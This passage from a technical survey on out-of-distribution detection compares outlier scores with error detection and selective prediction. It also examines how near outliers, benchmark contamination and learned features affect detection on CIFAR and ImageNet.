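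A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), changes the model itself by adding one extra class to the softmax. It proves that confidence in the original classes can then no longer grow without limit. In ReLU networks, the extra class eventually outweighs all the others as the input moves away from the training data.

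Another approach puts a distance-sensitive layer on top of the features. SNGP limits how much the network can stretch or squeeze distances between inputs, then replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process that uses the RBF kernel. The posterior network estimates the density of each class in feature space and multiplies it by the number of training examples in the class to get the evidence, so features far from every class should produce almost none. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, restates a theorem to this effect for NatPN. The theorem uses the same straight lines as Hein and colleagues' proof but reaches the opposite conclusion, because the features go to infinity as the input moves outward, and the density and evidence fall to zero.

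None of these three methods beat the plain network in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark. For ImageNet, SNGP scored 75.2% on near outliers and 76.7% on far outliers, while the plain network scored 77.7% and 77.9%. The posterior network was close to chance for ImageNet, and NatPN, the method with the theorem, was far below chance for CIFAR-10.

There is no contradiction, because the theorems describe the limit as $\delta$ goes to infinity, and pixel values have a maximum. As Salehi and colleagues note, a real image can therefore never produce unlimited confidence. A photograph of an apple is no closer to that limit than a photograph of a frog. Low confidence at infinity is a sensible property for a classifier, but it doesn't constrain the network's output for the apple.

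## Does detecting outliers show when a classifier will be wrong?

A good outlier detector may be poor at predicting a classifier's errors, because a classifier makes mistakes on familiar inputs and gets many unfamiliar ones right. Someone using a classifier has to decide whether to act on each answer or pass the input to a person. The source of the input matters to that decision only if it affects whether the answer is right.

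*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is inside them but appears in few training pictures. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign because of how its makers trained it. The car could misread any of these signs, but a detector that only checks for resemblance to the training data has no basis for flagging the third.

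### Familiar or shifted, right or wrong

An input can come from the training distribution or a shifted one, and the classifier's answer can be right or wrong. An ideal outlier detector and an ideal error detector disagree in two of the four cases:

| Input | Answer | Ideal outlier detector | Ideal error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | right | accepts | accepts |
| In-distribution | wrong | accepts | rejects |
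| Shifted | right | rejects | accepts |
| Shifted | wrong | rejects | rejects |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier can be wrong about an ordinary image and right about an outlier. A CIFAR-10 network misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog but recognized a cat in a heavily brightened picture, even though its accuracy on pictures brightened that much was only 38%. Milder brightening reduced accuracy from 94% to 80%, so an outlier detector that rejected all the mildly brightened pictures would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

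*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. It distinguishes the *residual hazard*, which increases when a wrong answer is accepted, from the *availability cost*, which increases when a right one is rejected. The paper proposes using the name "out-of-distribution monitor" only for checks on the input alone. Scores computed from a model's features or outputs, including all four standard outlier scores, would count as error detectors, and researchers would grade them on whether the model's answers are correct.

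### Selective prediction

*Selective prediction* lets a classifier withhold some of its answers. The system accepts an answer if its confidence score is above a threshold and withholds it otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted answers}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong accepted answers}}{\text{accepted answers}}$$

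A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The area under this curve (AURC) is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

AUROC can also measure how well a method detects errors, by comparing the scores of wrong and right answers. But Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that some methods change the classifier itself, and a method that makes the classifier worse may raise the AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot. AURC penalizes the method for those extra mistakes.

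An invented example shows how the better outlier detector can be worse for the user. A classifier receives eight in-distribution pictures, of which it gets five right and three wrong, and two outliers from unseen classes. From most to least suspicious, the detectors rank the ten inputs like this:

- Detector A: outlier, outlier, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong.
- Detector B: wrong, outlier, wrong, wrong, outlier, right, right, right, right, right.

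Detector A ranks both outliers above every in-distribution picture, so its AUROC on outliers is 100%. Detector B gets 12 of the 16 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 75%. The errors among the accepted answers are:

| Answers accepted | Wrong with A | Wrong with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| 6 | 3 (50%) | 1 (17%) |
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 |

Once A has rejected the outliers, it starts to discard right answers and keep wrong ones. The classifier in this example is unusually poor. If all eight in-distribution answers were right, A would be the better choice, so the choice depends on the mix of errors and outliers.

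### How many errors would a perfect outlier detector catch?

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect outlier detector, which they could do because they knew which pictures were outliers. They used three in-distribution datasets and two networks. Each dataset had nine outlier sets: three with unseen classes, three with altered pictures (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with *adversarial attacks*, which are tiny changes designed to fool the network. In the 18 tests with unseen classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. In the other tests, it caught an even smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

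The 93% depends on how many outliers the tests contain. With $n$ in-distribution inputs, an error rate of $e$ on them, and $m$ outliers from unseen classes, a perfect outlier detector catches this share of the errors:

$$\frac{m}{m + e\,n}$$

The CIFAR-10 network in the brightness example has an error rate of 6.3%. If every outlier counts as an error, a perfect outlier detector catches 94% of all errors on a test set of 10,000 ordinary inputs and 10,000 outliers. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, the classifier makes about 624 errors on the other 9,900, and the same detector catches 14% of all errors. An outlier detector could therefore miss a far larger share of errors in use than in a benchmark with many outliers.

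Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently on outliers than on errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, flags inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. It caught the largest share of errors but not of outliers.

### The softmax baseline against outlier scores

Jaeger and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts, including image corruptions and *sub-class shifts*, in which an unfamiliar kind of animal still belongs to a known class, such as an ape of a species missing from the training pictures. No method from the literature beat the plain softmax baselines across the range. Methods designed to detect outliers did best mainly on unseen classes that looked very different from the training data.

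With a large pretrained network on CIFAR-100, the softmax score had an AURC (lower is better) of 1.4% on ordinary test images, and Mahalanobis distance had 2.1%. The gap was much wider under sub-class shift, at 7.0% for softmax and 15.8% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on outliers from CIFAR-10, with 21.9% against 23.8% for softmax. However, Jaeger and colleagues excluded in-distribution mistakes from their tests on unseen classes, so missing those mistakes did not worsen a detector's score.

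They also found that rounding can make the softmax score look worse than it is. Computers often round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For the pretrained network on CIFAR-10, storing the numbers with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 86% to 95%.

More recent work largely agrees. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for outliers did worse at finding errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, ran a direct test, mixing ordinary test pictures with outliers and counting every accepted outlier as an error. They measured coverage on the in-distribution pictures only. These are their AURC figures for the four standard scores, in percent:

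| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 20.3 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Energy | 20.6 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 21.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 34.0 | 46.5 | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 22.1 | 34.7 | 26.1 | 10.3 |

The softmax score is the best of the four except on CIFAR-100's far outliers. AURC depends on the number of outliers in the mix, so the near and far columns can't be compared. The CIFAR-100 classifier was wrong on 23% of ordinary test pictures, which left many errors that had nothing to do with outliers. Outlier scores would be more likely to do well with a more accurate classifier.

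The same conflict can arise between training methods. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network normally and another with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but worse at separating its own mistakes from its correct answers on CIFAR-100. When they graded errors and outliers together, the normally trained network did better.

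### Why different uncertainty measures suit different tasks

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for the softmax score's success. They start from a *loss*, a rule that assigns a penalty to each prediction. Total uncertainty is the loss that the model expects from its averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the loss it would still expect if it knew the true class probabilities, and the epistemic part is the difference. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy split, with mutual information as the epistemic part. *Zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, gives a total uncertainty of

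$$1 - \max_c \bar p(c \mid x)$$

where $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction. This is the maximum softmax probability score, applied to an ensemble.

They then prove which order of acceptance is best. Suppose the system accepts $n$ inputs one at a time, and the $j$-th has expected loss $c_j$. The average loss over all levels of coverage is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j c_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_{k=j}^{n} \frac{1}{k}$$

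With three inputs, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Earlier inputs weigh more because they stay in the average at every later step, so the system should accept the inputs with the smallest expected loss first. If each wrong answer has a loss of one, the best score is the total uncertainty for zero-one loss.

Mutual information can fail badly at predicting when a classifier will be wrong. It is zero when every ensemble member makes the same 50/50 prediction, so the system would accept these predictions among the first and get half of them wrong.

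To test the theory, they trained *random forests*, which are ensembles of decision trees, on two datasets of tabular data. One predicts the type of forest cover from map data and the other classifies poker hands. The figures are average error rates among accepted answers, in percent:

| Measure used to withhold answers | Forest cover | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| Total, zero-one loss | 20.4 | 15.6 |
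| Total, logarithmic loss | 23.4 | 17.1 |
| Epistemic, zero-one loss | 23.3 | 19.3 |
| Mutual information | 27.6 | 22.4 |

Mutual information performed best at detecting outliers. With an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers was 86.0%, compared with 76.2% for the epistemic measure based on zero-one loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier explain that the zero-one measure ignores how confident the networks are. If three networks all choose "frog", with probabilities of 95%, 70% and 50%, the zero-one measure is zero, but mutual information is positive because the probabilities differ.

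The outlier experiments compared only epistemic measures, so they do not show that mutual information beats total uncertainty. Raina and Schmah found that total uncertainty beat mutual information on CIFAR-10. The experiments on outlier detection and selective prediction also used different kinds of model and data. The theory gives firmer support to the result for selective prediction, but it assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. They can't be accurate for an unseen class, because every answer the model can give is wrong, whatever probability it assigns.

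### The accuracy cost of outlier exposure

Training a classifier to detect outliers can also make it wrong more often. Li and colleagues, whose critique of outlier detection appeared in 2025, tested this with outlier exposure. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with an extra term in its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + 0.5\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

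Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $u$ gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The second term therefore trains the network to give every class the same probability when the input is a training outlier.

Detection improved on most of the six test sets with unseen classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures, and it fell by more than 10% on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and on pictures of the known classes from other collections. The network had learned to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of unfamiliar-looking pictures, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

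This result comes from one network trained with one set of outliers, so the size of the accuracy loss may not carry over to others. Accuracy also includes answers that a selective system would withhold. If the new mistakes have low confidence, the user would mostly see fewer answers rather than more errors.

Li and colleagues argue that using a network's outputs to detect covariate shift works against the network's design. A hospital usually wants a classifier that still works on images from another hospital's scanner, and engineers design networks to give the same answer despite such shifts.

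### Unseen classes are always errors

Defenders of outlier detection can rightly reply that a classifier is always wrong about inputs from unseen classes, so flagging such an input always removes an error. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and in their tests with unseen classes, every input that the perfect outlier detector rejected was an error. A classifier can be right about a shifted input only under covariate shift, and the standard benchmarks test for unseen classes.

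Before release, a developer can use a test set to estimate a classifier's error rate on familiar inputs, but that estimate does not apply to outliers. Hodge and colleagues stress that the evidence for a system's safety depends on assumptions about where it will operate, and outlier detection can signal that those assumptions no longer hold.

The reply justifies flagging unseen classes, but real detectors also flag familiar inputs, and even a perfect one misses the classifier's errors on in-distribution inputs. One remedy is to use two scores, one for outliers and one for errors, and accept an answer only if it passes both. When Li, Sha and colleagues added nearest-neighbour distance to the softmax score on CIFAR-100, the AURC fell by 3.3 points with far outliers but only 0.5 points with near ones. These gains are optimistic estimates, because the calculation uses the test data to pick the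 best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage.

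## What makes an outlier near, and how much harder is it to detect?

Near outliers are usually harder to detect than far ones, and they may be more common in practice. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) point out that a system for detecting disease will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of conditions, but only rarely from a completely broken sensor. How much harder near outliers are to detect depends on how nearness is measured, and existing measures often disagree.

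### Measuring nearness

Winkens and colleagues measure how often trained classifiers confuse an outlier with a known class. They merge the in-distribution set with the outlier set and train five networks to recognize all the classes of both, so these networks have seen labelled examples of the outlier classes. For a held-out picture $x$, let $c_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$, averaged over the five networks. The *confusion log probability* (CLP) of a set of outliers $D$ is

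$$\text{CLP}(D) = \log\left( \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{k \in \text{known}} c_k(x) \right)$$

The inner sum is the total probability that the networks assign to the known classes, all of which are wrong for an outlier. Suppose three pictures of leopards get totals of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The average is 0.15 and the CLP is −1.9. If pictures of oranges averaged 0.001, their CLP would be −6.9. Outliers with a CLP closer to zero are nearer to the known classes.

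With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, CIFAR-100's hundred classes have CLPs from −7.4 to −0.8, or average confusion of 0.06% to 45%. CIFAR-100, the standard near set for CIFAR-10, therefore contains both near and far outliers. Leopards look like cats and dogs, but nothing in CIFAR-10 looks like an orange or an oak tree. The house-number classes range from −12.1 to −7.6, so all are farther away than any class in CIFAR-100.

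Another approach uses distance in a class hierarchy. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. In this tree, a lynx is close to a black-footed cat and far from a tuba. The Semantic Shift Benchmark uses these distances to choose two sets of a thousand outlier classes each, *SSB-hard* and *SSB-easy*. This measure needs no classifier, but it compares only what classes mean, not how they look.

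Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, measure nearness separately for each classifier. Their outliers come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. For each outlier class $y$, they average the confidence $\kappa$ that the classifier $f$ gives to 150 pictures:

$$s(y \mid f) = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{i=1}^{150} \kappa(x_i \mid f)$$

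They sort the outlier classes by this average, form groups of a thousand classes, and pick eleven groups from the easiest to the hardest. The test uses 50 other pictures from each class. Across 525 ImageNet classifiers, detection got worse with each level until it was close to chance at the hardest.

Human judgement is the least developed measure of nearness. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades distorted pictures by how far human accuracy on them differs from accuracy on clean ones, in units of the normal spread between results. Accuracy changed significantly under 58 of the 65 distortion conditions. But this scale measures covariate shift. An equivalent scale for unseen classes would require people to judge whether a picture belongs to any of a thousand classes, which is hard even for trained annotators.

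*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead defines near outliers as images that look like the training data but differ in meaning. It checks the resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections.

### Are near outliers harder by definition?

Galil and colleagues' measure is partly circular, because the softmax score is bound to do badly on classes chosen for high confidence. But they grade the classes and test detection on different pictures, so the result shows that high confidence is a fairly stable property of a class, not an accident of particular photographs. It can't show that resemblance to a known class makes a class hard to detect.

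CLP is less circular, since the networks that compute it are not the detector being tested. But it still defines nearness by classifier failure, so a class that networks in general struggle with will tend to have a high CLP and a low detection rate, no matter how it looks to a person.

Measures of nearness can disagree sharply about the same class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, applied Mahalanobis distance to a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, trained on ImageNet-21K labels and then on ImageNet-1K labels. At the usual 95% threshold, the detector accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, a class that networks often confuse with sea lions. Yet a transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, recognized 92% of the same pictures and called only 6% of them sea lions. Judged by the detector's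 failures, the fur seal is about as near as an outlier can be. But if we take 6% as the average confusion, its CLP would be only about −2.8, well below the CLP of the nearest classes in CIFAR-100.

The detector also made mistakes that most people would not. It accepted 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

An outlier class that is hard for one classifier to detect may be easy for another. Galil and colleagues found that most outlier classes appeared at each of the eleven levels for at least one classifier. The viceroy butterfly is an exception, because all the classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. The viceroy looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is an ImageNet-1K class, apart from a black line across its hindwing.

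A test set built from one network's mistakes is biased against that network. ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 outliers that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to known classes. Every other classifier that Galil and colleagues tested did better on it than ResNet-50.

Far outliers are not always easy to detect either. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance accepted all of these, while the softmax score rejected them all. Blank images look nothing like ImageNet images, but they are evidently not far from them in ConvNeXt's features.

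### Building a near-outlier test set

Most benchmarks label whole datasets as near or far rather than measuring nearness. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) follows the OpenOOD groupings. In these, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, are near sets for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For ImageNet-1K, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets include iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

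CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share no classes, but some of their classes are similar. Winkens and colleagues found that their network failed to distinguish the pickup trucks and buses in CIFAR-100 from the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10.

Outliers for ImageNet are harder to find because its thousand classes cover so much of what people photograph. SSB-hard has 49,000 pictures from ImageNet-21K, and its makers relied on class names to keep the known classes out. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that names are not enough. Some outlier classes are kinds of a known class. For example, "rainbow lorikeet" is an outlier class in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but "lorikeet" is one of ImageNet's thousand. Other names are ambiguous. Most pictures in the class "police dog" show German shepherds, which are a known class.

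Bitterwolf and colleagues built *NINCO* ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting every picture themselves. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, more than half of them species from the nature website iNaturalist and the rest mostly foods, objects and scenes. They first checked that none of the names ImageNet gives its classes covered any of the new classes. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan, for example, because the known class is called both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, and only the second name is limited to the Bornean species. They then checked each picture for objects from ImageNet's thousand classes, with a network's five best guesses on screen as a reminder. They removed the picture if such an object was even partly visible or if they could not tell.

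*ImageNet-OOD* keeps ImageNet-21K as its source, to make the outliers look as much as possible like ImageNet pictures, but adds human checks. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it has 31,807 pictures from 637 classes chosen by hand to avoid ambiguity.

### Known classes among the outliers

An outlier set is *contaminated* if some of its pictures show a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet and found contamination in all of them. In some cases the label overlapped with a known class, such as "hayfield" with "hay". In others a known object happened to be in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife.

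Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured how much this matters, using the pictures left after the check. Their classifier was EVA02-L, a large vision transformer trained first to fill in hidden patches and then on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K labels. For each set, they report the best (lowest) FPR95 among 21 detectors. All figures are percentages.

| Outlier set | Pictures showing a known class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
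|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, because accepting a picture of a known class counts as a mistake. A detector that rejected every true outlier in Places and accepted 95% of the contaminated pictures, as it would with ordinary ImageNet pictures, would have an FPR95 of about 57%. The measured 25.3% is lower only because the detector rejected more than half of the contaminated pictures, perhaps because the known object was small or in the background. The benchmark counts these wrong rejections as correct.

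A test set can favour a weaker classifier if its outlier images also contain objects from ImageNet classes. In one picture from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognized the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the picture, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 called the animal a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the detector rejected the picture, which counted as correct.

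Cleaning also widens the gap in difficulty between outliers that are near and far in the hierarchy. On the full sets, the figures are 33.1% for SSB-hard and 30.0% for SSB-easy. After cleaning, they are 24.0% and 7.3%. The cleaned samples have only 208 and 151 pictures, but a 17-point difference is far too large to be sampling error.

Contamination also affects the "striped" textures in Li and colleagues' 2025 critique. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that pictures in this category often show zebras, an ImageNet class, so some of the confidence on these images may have been justified.

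### Differences in appearance

Hidden covariate shift distorts scores in the opposite direction, making a detector look better at detecting unseen classes than it is. If the outliers come from another website, or have a different style or resolution, the detector can use those differences, rather than the new class, to separate them from the training data.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, found that many modern detectors responded more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that many of their claimed improvements disappeared once the outliers came from the same source as the known classes. NINCO has no pictures of known classes, but it is more exposed to this problem because nearly all of its pictures come from outside ImageNet. A low FPR95 on NINCO could partly reflect the look of iNaturalist photographs.

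### The gap between near and far outliers

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports current figures for OpenOOD v1.5 with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. The table shows the AUROC in percent for three standard classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
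|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| GEN | 76.9 | 89.8 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 74.7 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 93.3 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 44.6 |

GEN measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are. The Mahalanobis score here first scales each feature vector to length one, and ASH removes many of the network's activations before computing an energy score.

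With the softmax baseline, the gap between near and far outliers is 9 to 13 points. On ResNet-50, a near outlier looks less suspicious than an ordinary ImageNet picture about one time in four, and a far outlier does so one time in seven. Newer scores have mostly widened the gap. On ResNet-50, ASH improves on the baseline by more than 10 points for far outliers but by only about 2 for near ones. On the two transformers, it is close to or below chance for both kinds of outlier.

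Shin and Kim designed an extra score specifically for near outliers. It measures how unusual an input's features are along the directions most active for its predicted class. Adding it raised the AUROC on near outliers for all 18 detectors they tried, on each of seven networks. ASH on ResNet-50 rose to 81.3%, still 14 points below its AUROC on far outliers.

The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, at less than 3 points for the softmax baseline. One likely reason is that many classes in the near set, such as oranges and oak trees, are far from any CIFAR-10 class.

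The EVA02-L results suggest that contamination does not explain the gap on ImageNet, even though SSB-hard has far more contaminated pictures than iNaturalist or OpenImage-O. Averaged over the benchmark's sets, the model's FPR95 is 25% on near outliers and 9% on far ones. With the cleaned samples, these fall to about 20% and 5%. The gap stays at about 16 points because Textures, a far set, also improves a lot when cleaned.

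### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues built *Fi-ImageNet-1k* to avoid contamination and hidden covariate shift. Their outliers come from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 pictures that researchers normally treat as in-distribution. Some of these pictures have the wrong label, and a few show nothing from any of the thousand classes.

An earlier project, ReImageNet, had reannotated all 50,000 pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain. For each of the 2,597, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence:

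- a description of the picture by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked as most similar
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators judged each picture independently. They could call it an outlier only if they could name what it showed and found no object from any ImageNet class in it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they dropped the picture as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

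The process produced 655 outliers. Another 962 pictures showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 pictures that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside all the classes, 197 contained a known object, so human judgement can be unreliable on this question.

The outliers cover 522 concepts. Of the outliers, 358 are close relatives of the class in the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel, a concert tuba as a French horn, or a diesel locomotive as an electric one. The other 297 are looser matches. For example, one picture of a cloud-filled sky was labelled "wool". Cloud and wool are far apart in meaning, so a hierarchy would probably not count this picture as near, even though someone evidently accepted the label.

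With EVA02-L and the best of the 21 detectors for each set, the FPR95 is 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO. Mahalanobis distance on scaled features was the best detector for both Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO, so the choice of score does not explain the difference between those two sets. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K labels has an FPR95 of 59.4% on NINCO and 80.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so the stronger EVA02-L lowers the rate by 42 points on NINCO but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

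Fi-ImageNet-1k looks less difficult when measured by AUROC. EVA02-L reaches 84.2% on it, slightly better than its 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, an older set with many contaminated images. The claim that Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest set therefore depends on using FPR95.

Two features of the set could explain its difficulty, and the experiments don't fully separate them. The outliers went through the same collection process as the in-distribution pictures, which leaves fewer differences in style for a detector to use. People had also mistaken them for a known class, so the set is selected by human error, much as ImageNet-O is selected by ResNet-50's errors.

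Close relatives of known classes are only part of the explanation. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with class names, and used the highest softmax probability as the score. The average FPR95 was 83.1% on the close relatives, but even the looser matches, at 75.6%, were harder than NINCO, at 60.9%.

However, the average FPR95 fell to 13.8% when the same models could also compare each picture with the correct names of the 522 outlier concepts. No real detector would have those names in advance, but the result shows that the features contain enough information to identify most of the outliers. Similarly, a network that had a class for the fur seals could usually recognize them.

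A set of 655 pictures is small, but large enough to establish that it is harder than NINCO. If a detector accepts a fraction $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn outliers, the standard error of that fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.65$ and $n = 655$, the standard error is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 69%. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew a thousand random subsets of 655 pictures from each of the other sets. The average FPR95 of the subsets stayed within 0.13 points of that of the full set, so a small sample does not by itself make a set look harder.

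The sample size limits finer comparisons. For each of the eight supervised models in the main test, the best two detectors differ by at most 2.6 points, too little to rank them reliably. The 655 pictures cover 522 concepts, most with only one picture, so the set can't be used to find which classes a detector misses most often. NINCO can be used for this because it has about 90 pictures per class.

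The confidence interval also doesn't measure how typical these outliers are. They are mislabelled images from one dataset, and the annotators kept only those they could confidently identify. The FPR95 of 65.0% is an estimate for images of that kind, and the near outliers a classifier encounters in use may be easier or harder to detect.

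## Why do supervised classifiers miss near outliers?

A classifier can miss a near outlier because its features don't separate the outlier from a known class, or because they do but the outlier score gives the difference too little weight. The first problem calls for different training, while a better score on the same network could fix the second. Li and colleagues measured both problems in their 2025 critique of outlier detection.

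### Features the network never learned

Classifier training favors features that separate the known classes. If the training set has no dogs, a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats does not reduce the loss, so training does not favor it.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as outliers, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a plot of the two directions in which the features vary most, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. This makes sense if the network distinguishes cats from vehicles by traits such as fur or legs, which dogs also have.

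The experiment does not prove that the features lack the information. The plot shows only two of 512 dimensions, and Mahalanobis distance could perform poorly because it weights the features badly. A stricter test needs a detector that can find the best weighting.

For that test, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features labelled as in-distribution or outlier, then tested it on features it had not seen. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which outliers will turn up. The test covered two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1K, with ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist photographs as outliers. The oracle still made errors on the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from an AUROC of 100% as an error that no detector using the same features can avoid. The limit would also apply to logit scores.

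The limit is only approximate, because the oracle is linear and some detectors are not. Suppose two known classes are centred at −3 and 3 on a line and the outliers at 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier can only rank the points from left to right, which gives an AUROC of 50%. Ranking them by distance to the nearest class centre gives about 93%. The oracle can also overestimate how separable unseen classes are, because it can use any visual difference between the two collections. ImageNet-OOD is the best of the three sets for estimating this separability because its pictures come from the same source as ImageNet's.

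Networks learn more of the missing features as they get larger, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues repeated the test on twelve models. The largest, the ViT-G/14 version of the self-supervised DINOv2, still had an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Networks trained without labels can therefore miss features too, although the dog experiment shows how a short list of labels can cause the problem.

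### Features the score drowns out

The best real detector did clearly worse than the oracle on each of these models, so the features contained information that the scores did not use.

Li and colleagues measured this by removing directions from the feature space before computing Mahalanobis distance. They found the principal components of the combined in-distribution and outlier features, which are the directions in which those features vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Like the oracle, the procedure needs the outliers in advance, so it can't be used as a detector in practice.

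Throwing features away can help because of how the distance adds up. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, by Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), splits the squared distance from a class centre into one term for each independent direction:

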